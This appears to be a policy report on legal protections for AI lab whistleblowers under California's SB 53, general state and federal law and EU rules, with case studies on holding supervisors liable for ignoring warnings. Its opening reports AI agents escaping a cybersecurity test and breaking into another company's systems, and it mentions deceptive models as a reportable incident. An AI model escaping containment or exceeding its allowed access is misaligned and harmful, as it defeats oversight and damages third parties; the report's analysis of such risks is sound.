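In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body, and conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected her. A covered employee in California would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the agents could cause a billion dollars in damage, or injure dozens of people, in one attack. Her case would have been much easier if the faulty test environment also breached OpenAI's published framework, because she could then have reported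 a violation without estimating the damage.

### The internal channel

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports about catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53. It must send the person who made the report a monthly update on the status of its investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in the report.

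OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for safety concerns, but the company must now give a monthly update to any covered employee who uses the anonymous channel to report a catastrophic danger. It must also report to its directors every quarter, which should make it harder for the board to claim later that it wasn't told. But the company can meet both requirements by reporting that it investigated and decided to do nothing.

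An employee can use SB 53's anonymous reporting channel if she believes "in good faith" that her information shows a danger or violation, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her. The company could often guess who she was, since few people may be eligible to use the channel and SB 53 does not forbid the company from trying to identify her. The law also does not define a "reasonable" process, so a developer could put its own legal team in charge, even though those lawyers owe their duty to the company.

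### Why the bill lost its contractors

In April 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysed a version of the bill that protected all of a developer's employees, whatever their job, though its harm threshold was higher, at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. A later version also protected contractors, but lawmakers removed that protection shortly before the final vote.

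The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, lists the removal of contractors among several amendments that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Others dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*, the late changes came out of discussions that involved the governor's office, technology companies and advocacy groups. Neither account gives a reason specific to contractors. The trade associations' published objection was to having any special whistleblower rules for one industry, so removing contractors may simply have been one of the easier concessions to make.

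The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, would lose protection as a result. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch consider this a serious loss, because outside evaluators have less reason than employees to want a model to succeed. A developer can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from taking a concern to a regulator, or even to the developer's own board. Some contractors might still win protection by arguing in court that they are really employees. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could work for people with long-term, full-time contracts with a single company. It would be little help to a specialist hired for three weeks to test one model.

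### How the general law fills some of the gaps

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers every employee in every industry. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. She can report it to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over her, or another employee with authority to investigate or correct the violation. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, quotes the statute's text, which protects her even if reporting is part of her job. This matters at AI labs, where many of the people likely to find a dangerous result are employed to look for one.

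Before SB 53, section 1102.5 gave little protection to an engineer whose company ignored its own safety framework, because breaking a voluntary promise was not generally illegal. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their frameworks and allows the Attorney General to seek up to $1 million for each violation. Any employee can therefore report a breach under section 1102.5, including product engineers and salespeople with no responsibility for safety. The same applies to a false public statement about catastrophic risk or an incident the developer failed to report.

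This helps an employee more when the company's framework makes specific promises. She can point to a missing test if the framework promises to run a named test before every release, but she will struggle to show a breach if it promises only to consider further safeguards "as appropriate", as many frameworks do. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the company follows a new version that an employee thinks dangerously weakens a commitment, she has to prove a catastrophic risk instead, which only covered employees can do under SB 53.

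Both laws let employees use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. SB 53 itself sets no confidentiality requirements for reports to the state, an omission the Institute for Law & AI criticises. However, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that existing law already requires officials to keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review.

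### The contributing-factor test

SB 53 deals with the problem of pretext through the contributing-factor test, which divides the burden of proof between the employee and the company.

Suppose a covered safety engineer tells her manager on 1 March that the company released a model without a test that its framework requires. On 20 March the company dismisses her for copying internal documents to a personal account, which she did. She sues and produces a message in which her manager complains to HR about the report and asks what else HR knows about her.

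The engineer must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal (a "preponderance of the evidence"), though it need not have been the main reason. The message and the short gap between the report and the dismissal would probably be enough. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. Proving that she copied the documents is not enough. If three colleagues copied similar documents, the company will probably lose if it only warned them and win if it dismissed them all, even though the manager resented her report.

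The engineer does not have to prove that the stated reason was false. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), an employment-law guide, reports that the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that claims under section 1102.5 follow the same approach. But the test helps only if the law protected the report. If the engineer had gone to a journalist, SB 53 would give her no claim for that disclosure, even if the company had clearly dismissed her for it.

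An employee can also ask a court for a temporary order while her case continues. The judge must consider whether retaliation would discourage her colleagues from reporting, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. SB 53 does not specify damages, but its remedies add to those available under other laws. Under section 1102.5, for example, an employer that breaks the law owes damages as well as a civil penalty of up to $10,000. Employees who complain to the state's Labor Commissioner instead generally have one year to file, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*.

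The $10,000 penalty is trivial for a frontier lab, at 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. A lawsuit for damages would deter a company more, especially when departing staff could lose valuable shares.

### Whether SB 53 is too narrow

Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that SB 53's definitions are so restrictive that whistleblowers will hardly be able to use it. She objects that the law leaves out many employees, sets an arbitrary threshold for harm, and requires more than a good-faith concern. Before the bill passed, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued against it, saying that existing law already protected AI staff and that SB 53 would cause confusion by rewriting the rules for one industry.

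Luskin is right that nobody knows exactly who counts as a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the wording probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, and perhaps anyone in information security, since the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. But a court could limit it to the team that handles catastrophic risks. An engineer has to decide whether to report before any court has settled this, and that uncertainty is a reason to stay quiet. However, every employee, covered or not, can report a violation of SB 53 under section 1102.5, so the exclusion is less severe than it first appears.

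Luskin's objection to the standard of belief is weaker, because an employee needs reasonable cause, not proof, and many whistleblower laws require something similar. She also lists only the three kinds of critical safety incident that involve actual harm. The fourth is a deceptive model, which can count as an incident before it has hurt anyone.

The strongest objection to SB 53 is its threshold for harm. The law protects an engineer who reports a danger only if she reasonably expects more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but she can seldom tell whether a flaw might injure 30 people or 300. The harm must also come from a single incident, which excludes a chatbot that harms hundreds of users one at a time. And the law covers only certain kinds of risk, which exclude a model that helps a criminal gang attack hospitals at the gang's direction, however many patients die. The Institute for Law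 & AI notes that New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, can cover a significant danger to even one person.

The trade associations replied that even the existing wording was too subjective, since researchers often disagree about what is risky. They wanted a clear threshold, such as a violation of law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has for decades protected government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, without requiring a catastrophe. That record shows that courts can apply the standard, though it may work less well for AI, where the evidence is often more speculative.

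Existing law was insufficient, contrary to the associations' claim. Section 1102.5 protected only reports of illegal conduct. Another provision they cited deals with unsafe working conditions, which would not normally include a danger that a model poses to the public. Sarbanes-Oxley, the federal law passed after the Enron fraud, mainly protects reports of fraud and violations of securities rules, although the associations said it protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. One developer, Anthropic, however, supported the bill and listed its whistleblower protections among the reasons.

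Critics and supporters also disagree about who should have to warn the public. SB 53 requires a developer to assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. But Ganz and Koch observe that a developer that discovers a specific danger does not have to disclose it before it causes harm, unless the danger is a deceptive model. An employee may therefore have to risk her career to tell the state something her employer could lawfully keep to itself. Ganz and Koch think California could shift some of the responsibility for warning the public to companies by asking for detailed risk assessments and hiring officials who understand them.

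### Federal law

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has instead passed separate laws covering particular industries and kinds of wrongdoing, and the two best known deal with finance.

Sarbanes-Oxley (2002) mainly covers companies with publicly traded securities, so staff at privately held labs usually fall outside it. It protects employees who report suspected fraud or violations of securities rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. It could protect an engineer at a listed company who reported that executives had misled shareholders about a model's dangers, but not one who reported only that the model was dangerous.

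In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court made Sarbanes-Oxley easier for whistleblowers to use. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at UBS, said the bank had dismissed him after he complained of pressure to skew his reports. An appeals court held that he had to prove UBS acted with retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that Murray had to show that his complaint contributed to his dismissal, but not that anyone at the bank bore him ill will.

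The Dodd-Frank Act (2010) offers whistleblowers more money, including double back pay, but protects fewer of them. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, reported suspected securities violations to senior management, and the company dismissed him before he told the SEC. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation did not apply to him, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC. The ruling supports AIWI's warning about reporting only inside the company, since an employee who does so can lose a remedy she would have had by going straight to the regulator.

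Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would directly protect AI staff who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger broke no law and fell far short of SB 53's threshold. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says that the bill's definition of an AI violation includes a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger. An employee could therefore report a decision to ignore a warning without having to find another rule that the decision broke, though the bill would not penalise the manager responsible.

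According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill would let staff take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and win reinstatement and double back pay if the company retaliated. It would also stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration, a practice that Luskin notes SB 53 permits. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extended the protections to contractors, but Luskin and Legal 500 describe the original bill as already covering independent contractors.

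Congress had passed none of this by early November 2026. Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Legal 500 still described it as pending on 5 November. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

Federal legislation could also weaken California's protections. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described a draft Senate bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also block states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. If Congress displaced SB 53's transparency rules, Californian employees would lose the right to report breaches of them under section 1102.5, unless the federal law created similar duties. The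 bill was unlikely to pass because President Trump had suggested that existing powers were enough.

### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive protects more people than SB 53, including contractors and any relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. It also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes that the employer retaliated, and the employer has to justify its actions.

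The directive also generally protects someone who goes to the press after reporting a breach to the authorities, if nobody takes appropriate action within the deadline. She can go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. SB 53 has no equivalent protection for going public, even in an emergency.

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies the directive to breaches of that Act. According to Kodama and Chen, this gives employees whose contracts fall under EU law enforceable protection from August 2026. They can report to the European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, through its online whistleblower tool. Employees in San Francisco can also use the tool, but SB 53 does not list the Office as a recipient, so Californian law may not protect them.

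The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, while Meta declined to sign the Code. Signatories promise to keep channels open for raising concerns, allow staff to challenge decisions about risk, and tell workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year. They also promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from work done for the company, provided the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. That wording appears to include contractors and sets no threshold of 50 casualties. Because the promise is part of a compliance code, a worker would probably find it harder to enforce than a right in employment law.

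### New York and the 2026 state laws

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier version as protecting both employees and contractors and imposing a $10,000 penalty for each violation of those protections. Lawmakers later amended the Act, so staff would be unwise to rely on that description. New York's general whistleblower law already offers them more reliable protection, because it covers both employees and contractors who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

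In September 2026, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* describes the law's rules for auditors but mentions no new protection for lab staff. Audits would give outsiders another way to find problems, but an auditor who finds one may still need protection if the developer wants to keep it quiet.

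### Who has to report, and who has to act

| Law | Right to report | Company's duty to run a channel | Personal duty to report or act |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered employees, about catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Yes, for large frontier developers | None |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees, about violations of law | None | None |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors, about violations and substantial dangers | None | None |
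| Sarbanes-Oxley | Mainly staff of public companies, about fraud and securities violations | Yes, for accounting complaints at listed companies | Only for certain lawyers |
| Dodd-Frank | People who report securities violations to the SEC | None | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Employees and contractors, about AI dangers and violations | None | None |
| EU directive and Article 87 | Workers, including contractors, about breaches of listed EU laws | Yes, for companies with 50 or more workers | None |
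| EU Code of Practice | Promise of non-retaliation for reports of systemic risk to authorities | Yes, for signatories | None |

The exception for lawyers shows that legislators can impose a personal duty to report. Under SEC rules made after Sarbanes-Oxley, a lawyer who represents a public company before the SEC and finds evidence of a serious violation must tell the company's chief legal officer or chief executive. If that officer does not respond appropriately, the lawyer must generally take the matter to the board or one of its committees. No comparable statutory rule requires a safety manager at an AI lab to take a concern above an executive, although laws in some other industries hold individual supervisors responsible for inaction.

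Telling the government does not guarantee action either. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene against a catastrophic risk if no law has been broken. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from developers, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Even if a covered employee followed SB 53 exactly and persuaded the state that a model was dangerous, the developer might still be free to release it.

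## How other industries hold supervisors responsible for inaction

Managers in some industries, including finance, food and nuclear power, can face personal penalties for doing nothing about a problem that someone else created. Legislators and courts have had to decide when doing nothing amounts to helping cause a violation.

### When inaction counts as a cause

Suppose an engineer warns her manager that a safeguard fails, the manager ignores her, and a month later a criminal exploits the flaw. Thousands of people failed to prevent the crime in a loose sense, including colleagues who had never heard of the safeguard, but the law singles out the manager because he had a duty to act.

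Under the ordinary test of causation, a court considers whether the harm would have happened anyway. When the wrong is a failure to act, the court has to imagine the result of a step that nobody took, and the manager can nearly always argue that the step would have changed nothing. Some statutes therefore require less proof. Under U.S. Code provisions on insider trading, the SEC can penalise someone who controls a trader and knowingly or recklessly fails to maintain a required policy, if the failure "substantially contributed to or permitted" the illegal trade. Because the wording includes "permitted", it is enough that the failure allowed the trade to happen.

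Four questions recur across industries:

- Did the supervisor know of the problem, or see warning signs that should have prompted questions?
- Did the supervisor have the authority to intervene?
- Could the supervisor have taken reasonable steps?
- Would those steps probably have made a difference?

Few rules require a yes to all four, and they differ most on knowledge and on the likely difference to the outcome.

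### Four executives and a false bid

In 1991 Salomon Brothers was one of the main dealers in US government bonds. The Treasury barred bidders from seeking more than 35% of an auction at any one yield, a limit it had adopted after several very large bids by Paul Mozer, the head of Salomon's government trading desk. On 21 February, at an auction of $9 billion in notes, Salomon bid the maximum for itself and twice more in the names of customers who knew nothing about it. It won 56.7% of the notes. The SEC's *In the Matter of John H. Gutfreund* (1992) describes what Mozer's superiors did when they found out.

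They found out almost by accident. A bank affiliated with one of the customers had bid in the same auction, so the Treasury wrote to that customer about the total of their bids and sent Mozer a copy. On 24 April Mozer showed the letter to his supervisor, John Meriwether, and admitted to one false bid, which he falsely claimed was the only one. He also said he had told the customer it was a clerk's error and asked them to keep the matter confidential.

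Meriwether warned Mozer that his career was at risk and called the firm's president, Thomas Strauss, the same day. Meriwether and Strauss met the next morning with Donald Feuerstein, the chief legal officer, and a few days later with John Gutfreund, the chief executive. Feuerstein said that the bid was a criminal act. He said the law probably did not require them to report it, but they had to tell the government anyway. The four agreed to go to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, but each left with a different idea of how they would do it.

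Nobody discussed investigating Mozer or restricting his trading. Each man later explained why he had left this to someone else:

- Meriwether believed that once he had told Strauss, he had no further responsibility unless someone gave him instructions.
- Strauss believed that Meriwether and Feuerstein would take whatever steps were necessary.
- Feuerstein believed that the government would tell Salomon how to investigate once it had the report.
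- Gutfreund believed that the other executives would handle it.

Mozer, meanwhile, kept his job and his powers. On 25 April, the day of the first meeting, Salomon submitted a bid that overstated a customer's order by $1 billion. On 22 May it overstated another order by $500 million. Feuerstein repeatedly urged Gutfreund and Strauss to report the February bid. Gutfreund considered it a minor aberration and did not mention it when he met Treasury officials on 10 June to discuss the May auction. Salomon disclosed the bid only on 9 August, after outside lawyers investigating the May auction had found several others. The board had learned of it the day before.

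All four executives resigned that month. Gutfreund agreed never again to serve as chairman or chief executive of a securities firm and paid $100,000. Strauss accepted a six-month suspension and a $75,000 penalty, and Meriwether accepted a three-month suspension and a $50,000 penalty. They settled without admitting or denying the findings. Salomon paid $290 million. Mozer pleaded guilty to two counts of making false statements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mozer Pleads Guilty* (1993).

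Three of the four questions were easy to answer. The executives knew about the bid, and their lawyer had called it a crime. They had authority over Mozer, because in late June, when the press was asking about the May auction, Gutfreund and Strauss told him not to bid aggressively. They could also have taken simple steps. The SEC suggested questioning the desk's clerk, keeping Mozer away from customer bids for a while, or checking those bids with the customers. Reviewing the February paperwork would have exposed the second false bid.

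The SEC made a much weaker case that those steps would have made a difference, claiming only that limits on Mozer "might have" prevented the later violations. This is more convincing for the May bid than for the April one, which came a day after his confession. But the SEC did not have to prove that the limits would have worked, because the test under the statute was whether the supervisors had acted reasonably to prevent violations.

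Meriwether's penalty is the most instructive for AI labs. He passed the warning up on the day he received it, which is roughly what OpenAI's policy expects of its managers. The SEC called this appropriate and responsible, but held that he still had to supervise Mozer until someone told him not to. It also held that when several supervisors know about wrongdoing, they must clearly assign the response to particular people.

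Feuerstein had given good advice and repeated it. The SEC did not charge him, but used the case to explain that a legal or compliance officer becomes a supervisor when he has enough "responsibility, ability or authority" to affect an employee's conduct. Such an officer should recommend limits on the employee and check that management adopts them. If management does nothing, he should consider going to the board, resigning or telling the regulator. The head of a lab's safety team may be in a similar position, senior enough to join the discussion but without direct control of the product team. By the SEC's reasoning, advising against a release might not be enough if the safety head takes no further action when it goes ahead.

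### The securities rule and its defence

The rule behind the case appears in the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*. The SEC can sanction a broker-dealer, or an individual who works for one, for failing "reasonably to supervise" someone under their supervision who then breaks securities law. It can censure individuals, limit their activities, suspend them for up to a year or bar them from the industry. A separate section of the U.S. Code allows civil penalties for the same failure.

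A supervisor has a complete defence if two conditions hold. First, the firm had procedures, and a system for applying them, that it could reasonably expect to prevent and detect such violations as far as practicable. Second, the supervisor carried out his own duties under those procedures and had no reasonable cause to believe that anyone was ignoring them. A manager who reviews trades every week as the firm requires is therefore protected even if a trader deceives him, until he has good reason to think that the trader is bypassing the review. Salomon's executives could not use this defence because the firm had no adequate procedures for detecting false bids.

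This defence gives managers a reason to build a working system before anything goes wrong, and it addresses the complaint that they would otherwise be liable for all their subordinates' misconduct. The risk is that firms will write procedures mainly to protect their executives. The second condition limits this risk, since a manager cannot rely on a procedure that he has reason to believe is not followed in practice.

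The SEC has used the rule against individuals many times since. Two research executives at Salomon's successor, Salomon Smith Barney, settled claims that they had failed to supervise Jack Grubman, a telecoms analyst who published fraudulent research, according to Investment Executive's *SEC settles with former Saloman research executives*. In *Collins v. SEC*, Judge Williams recounted that the SEC had fined one supervisor $310,000.

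Supervisors also win some of these cases. In a 2015 initial decision, an SEC administrative judge found that Charles Yancey, an executive at the broker Penson, had not failed to supervise two employees accused of helping it break trading rules. In 2009, the SEC brought a case against Urban, the general counsel of a broker-dealer. An administrative judge took a broad view of when a lawyer counts as a supervisor, which alarmed the profession. The commissioners then split evenly and dismissed the case, leaving the judge's decision without effect, according to Kelley Drye's *Doing the Right Thing Finally Pays Off for General Counsel of Broker-Dealer*. So nearly two decades after Feuerstein, compliance officers still could not be sure when they counted as supervisors.

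These cases show that a regulator can enforce the rule against named people, but not that the rule makes supervisors take warnings more seriously, because a warning that a manager handled well for fear of being penalized leaves no enforcement record.

### Liability without knowledge

US food and drug law makes some executives criminally liable for violations they knew nothing about. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a small drug company that had shipped mislabelled and substandard medicines. The Court held that the offence, a misdemeanour, extended to anyone with a responsible share in the transaction, whether or not they knew of the fault. Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

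*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the doctrine to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. Park's legal department told him that the divisional vice-president was dealing with the problem. He decided there was nothing more useful he could do. At the next inspection, inspectors still found signs of rodents. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, and he paid a fine of $250.

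Delegating the work did not clear Park of liability, partly because inspectors had earlier told him about similar conditions at a Philadelphia warehouse, which gave him reason to doubt the people he relied on. The prosecution had to show that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he had failed to do so. An executive can argue in his defense that he was powerless to prevent a violation, but it is not enough to say that he trusted somebody else to prevent it. Later penalties have been heavier. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two executives of Quality Egg, whose eggs had caused a large salmonella outbreak.

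If executives are liable only for what they know, they have a reason to discourage bad news, or at least to keep it out of writing. The doctrine removes this incentive, because under *Park* ignorance does not protect them. But it also lets prosecutors convict someone whom many people would consider blameless, and the main safeguard against this is the prosecutors' own restraint. The doctrine also works best where everyone agrees what a violation looks like, and a jury can recognise a rat-infested warehouse much more easily than an inadequately tested model.

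### What directors and officers owe under Delaware law

Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a duty of oversight that originated in *Caremark* (1996), a decision about a healthcare company. Directors can be liable for making no real effort to set up a system that brings them important information, or for consciously ignoring the warnings it produces.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows how the first kind of claim applies to a dangerous product. After a listeria outbreak that killed three people, the ice cream maker Blue Bell recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. According to JD Supra, the board had no food-safety committee, no regular process for management to report on food safety, and no schedule for discussing it. Nominal compliance with federal food-safety rules did not show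 that the board itself was monitoring the risk. According to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation* (2019), the court gave directors wide freedom to design a system but required them to "make a good faith effort — i.e., try". The ruling let the shareholders' claim proceed and did not decide whether the directors were liable.

*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) extended the duty of oversight to officers, the executives who run a company day to day. Shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources at McDonald's, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing staff himself. He argued that only directors owed this duty. Vice Chancellor Laster disagreed, partly because full-time executives are far better placed to notice trouble than directors who meet a few times a year. An officer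 must address warning signs in his own area or report them upward. If a sign is particularly egregious, he may have to report it even when it concerns another department.

Laster also discussed a federal case against officers of the airline Tower Air, who had allegedly done nothing when the director of safety told them about problems with aircraft maintenance. The appeals court let the claim proceed because it thought only bad faith could explain such inaction. A safety lead at an AI lab who gives executives a documented warning of lethal danger would create much the same evidence.

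Yet these claims rarely succeed. The person suing must prove bad faith, so an honest but careless response to a warning is not enough. The claim also belongs to the company, so the board controls it unless shareholders persuade a court that the board is unfit to decide. Simpson Thacher (2023) reports that the court dismissed the McDonald's lawsuit on 1 March, less than five weeks after the ruling on officers. Chancellor Allen, who wrote the Caremark opinion, thought a demanding test was probably good for shareholders because it made capable people more willing to serve on boards.

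### Duties with a named person and a deadline

Nuclear regulation offers the clearest example of a duty to pass on a warning. Under the federal rule 10 CFR Part 21, a company that operates a nuclear plant or supplies safety-related parts must evaluate a suspected defect, normally within 60 days of discovering it. If the defect could create a substantial safety hazard, the company must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days of finishing the evaluation. It must then send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a first notice within two days and a written one within 30. Directors and responsible officers who knowingly and consciously fail to give notice face civil penalties.

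Part 21, the nuclear rule, sets a deadline and a penalty, which OpenAI's policy lacks. It also covers defects that are nobody's fault, and an AI safety concern may likewise involve no misconduct. But an engineer can check a valve against its specification, while most of a frontier model's behaviour has no comparable specification. An AI version of the rule would therefore need a different trigger, such as a failed test that the developer's own safety framework requires.

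Britain's Senior Managers Regime, introduced for banks in 2016 and later extended to most financial firms, addresses the kind of confusion over responsibility that existed among Salomon's executives. Each firm must give regulators a written statement of what every senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that area if they did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. The original legislation required managers to prove that they had taken such steps. Parliament reversed this in 2016, so the regulator now has to prove that they did not.

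The case closest to a technology company's work comes from the British bank TSB. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB properly checked whether its main supplier was ready. He accepted assurances too easily, and an executive at an AI lab who relies on a contractor's safety tests could make the same mistake.

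The US Sentencing Guidelines work indirectly: a company convicted of a federal crime can receive a lower fine if it had an effective compliance programme. Among other things, the programme must include appropriate discipline for people who commit crimes and for people who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent or detect them. The reduction takes three points off a "culpability score" that starts at five. With no other adjustments, this lowers the fine range from 1–2 times a base amount to 0.4–0.8 times. For a base of $100 million, the fine would be $40–80 million instead of $100–200 million.

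This gives a company a good financial reason to punish managers who ignore warnings of crime, but not those who ignore an engineer's warning about a danger that breaks no law. A company also generally loses the reduction if it unreasonably delays reporting the offence to the government, as Salomon did for more than three months.

### The loss of Columbia

Investigators of industrial accidents often object that rules holding supervisors responsible for inaction focus blame on one negligent person when the whole organisation has failed. The classic example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle's left wing. The wing broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

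NASA engineers had seen the strike on film the day after launch. They estimated the damage with a model that had been tested only on far smaller pieces of debris, and they did not trust the result. Engineers tried three times to get images of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Managers did not pursue the requests, in part because the engineers had not gone through the proper channels and nobody could point to a requirement for the images. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have demanded proof that it was safe.

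The board described these decisions in detail, including those of the manager who chaired the mission team. But it considered NASA's culture as much a cause of the accident as the foam. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and each safe return had made the next strike look like a maintenance problem. Managers were also under pressure to meet a launch date for the International Space Station. The board warned that when investigations stop at a technical fault and an individual's error, organizations tend only to fix the fault and replace the person. It recommended an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule.

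The Columbia board also asked NASA to study what it could have done if managers had discovered the damage early in the flight. NASA concluded that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been challenging but feasible. No one can know whether it would have worked, but this was better evidence than the SEC had in the Salomon case, because NASA examined crew supplies, launch preparations and the time available.

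An organisation and the people in it can both be to blame. Columbia's crew might have had a chance if the manager of the mission team had asked for the images. But punishing her would have done little for the next crew unless NASA also changed who decided and what counted as proof, because a different manager under the same pressure might well have made the same decision.

### Personal liability and non-punitive reporting

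One argument for personal liability is that corporate fines are weak. Shareholders pay them, often years later, when the executive who ignored the warning may have left with a bonus. A suspension penalizes the person who made the choice. Liability also gives a middle manager an argument against a superior who wants to hide a problem, since both would be at risk. And it discourages people from assuming that someone else is acting, as four capable men each did at Salomon.

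In aviation, fear of punishment can lead to deaths. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an ambiguous clearance, descended too early on the approach to Washington's Dulles airport, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA flight made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

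The Aviation Safety Reporting System was set up in 1976 to uncover such near misses. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) discovers a violation by other means, it will generally waive any fine or suspension for a person who reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or people with a recent record of violations.

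An AI lab could apply the same principle to a researcher who mistakenly leaves a test environment connected to the internet. She will probably be the first to notice, and the mistake becomes more dangerous with every hour she delays reporting it. If she expects to lose her job, she may quietly close the connection and hope that the model did nothing while it was open. The lab is much more likely to find out what happened if it promises not to punish prompt, honest reports.

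Supporters of non-punitive reporting can also support liability for supervisors. The pilot is protected for his own honest mistake, whereas Gutfreund learned of a crime and left the culprit in place. Aviation uses both approaches. Pilots at US airlines can report errors without penalty, but each airline must name an "accountable executive" who controls the money and staff and remains responsible for safety.

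The two approaches conflict when a manager has to report his own poor judgement. Suppose he dismissed an engineer's warning in March and realises in May that it was correct. If admitting this could get him suspended, he may stay silent and hope that the model causes no harm. A sensible rule would reduce or remove the penalty if he corrects himself promptly, before anyone else discovers the problem, and keep the full penalty if he conceals it.

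Hindsight bias is harder to correct, because it affects the people who judge the supervisor. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. Of those who considered the decision in advance, 24% thought the precaution necessary. Others received the same information but were also told that a flood had occurred, and 57% of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Telling people to disregard the outcome made no significant difference.

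This criticism applies less to the Salomon case, since a lawyer told the executives at the time that the bid was a crime. Warnings at AI labs will often be less clear. A manager may read fifty worrying test results in a year, dismiss all of them for plausible reasons, and be wrong about one. After an accident, that one will look obvious, as the foam strike did. Written reasons give the manager some protection, because a tribunal can judge them on the evidence available that day. They also let the engineer see whether anyone considered her warning. But managers may start writing for the tribunal and stop every project that attracts a complaint. A defence like the one in securities law, which protects a manager who followed a working procedure in good faith, would reduce that temptation.

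### Which of these rules reach AI companies

| Rule | What makes an individual responsible | Reach at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
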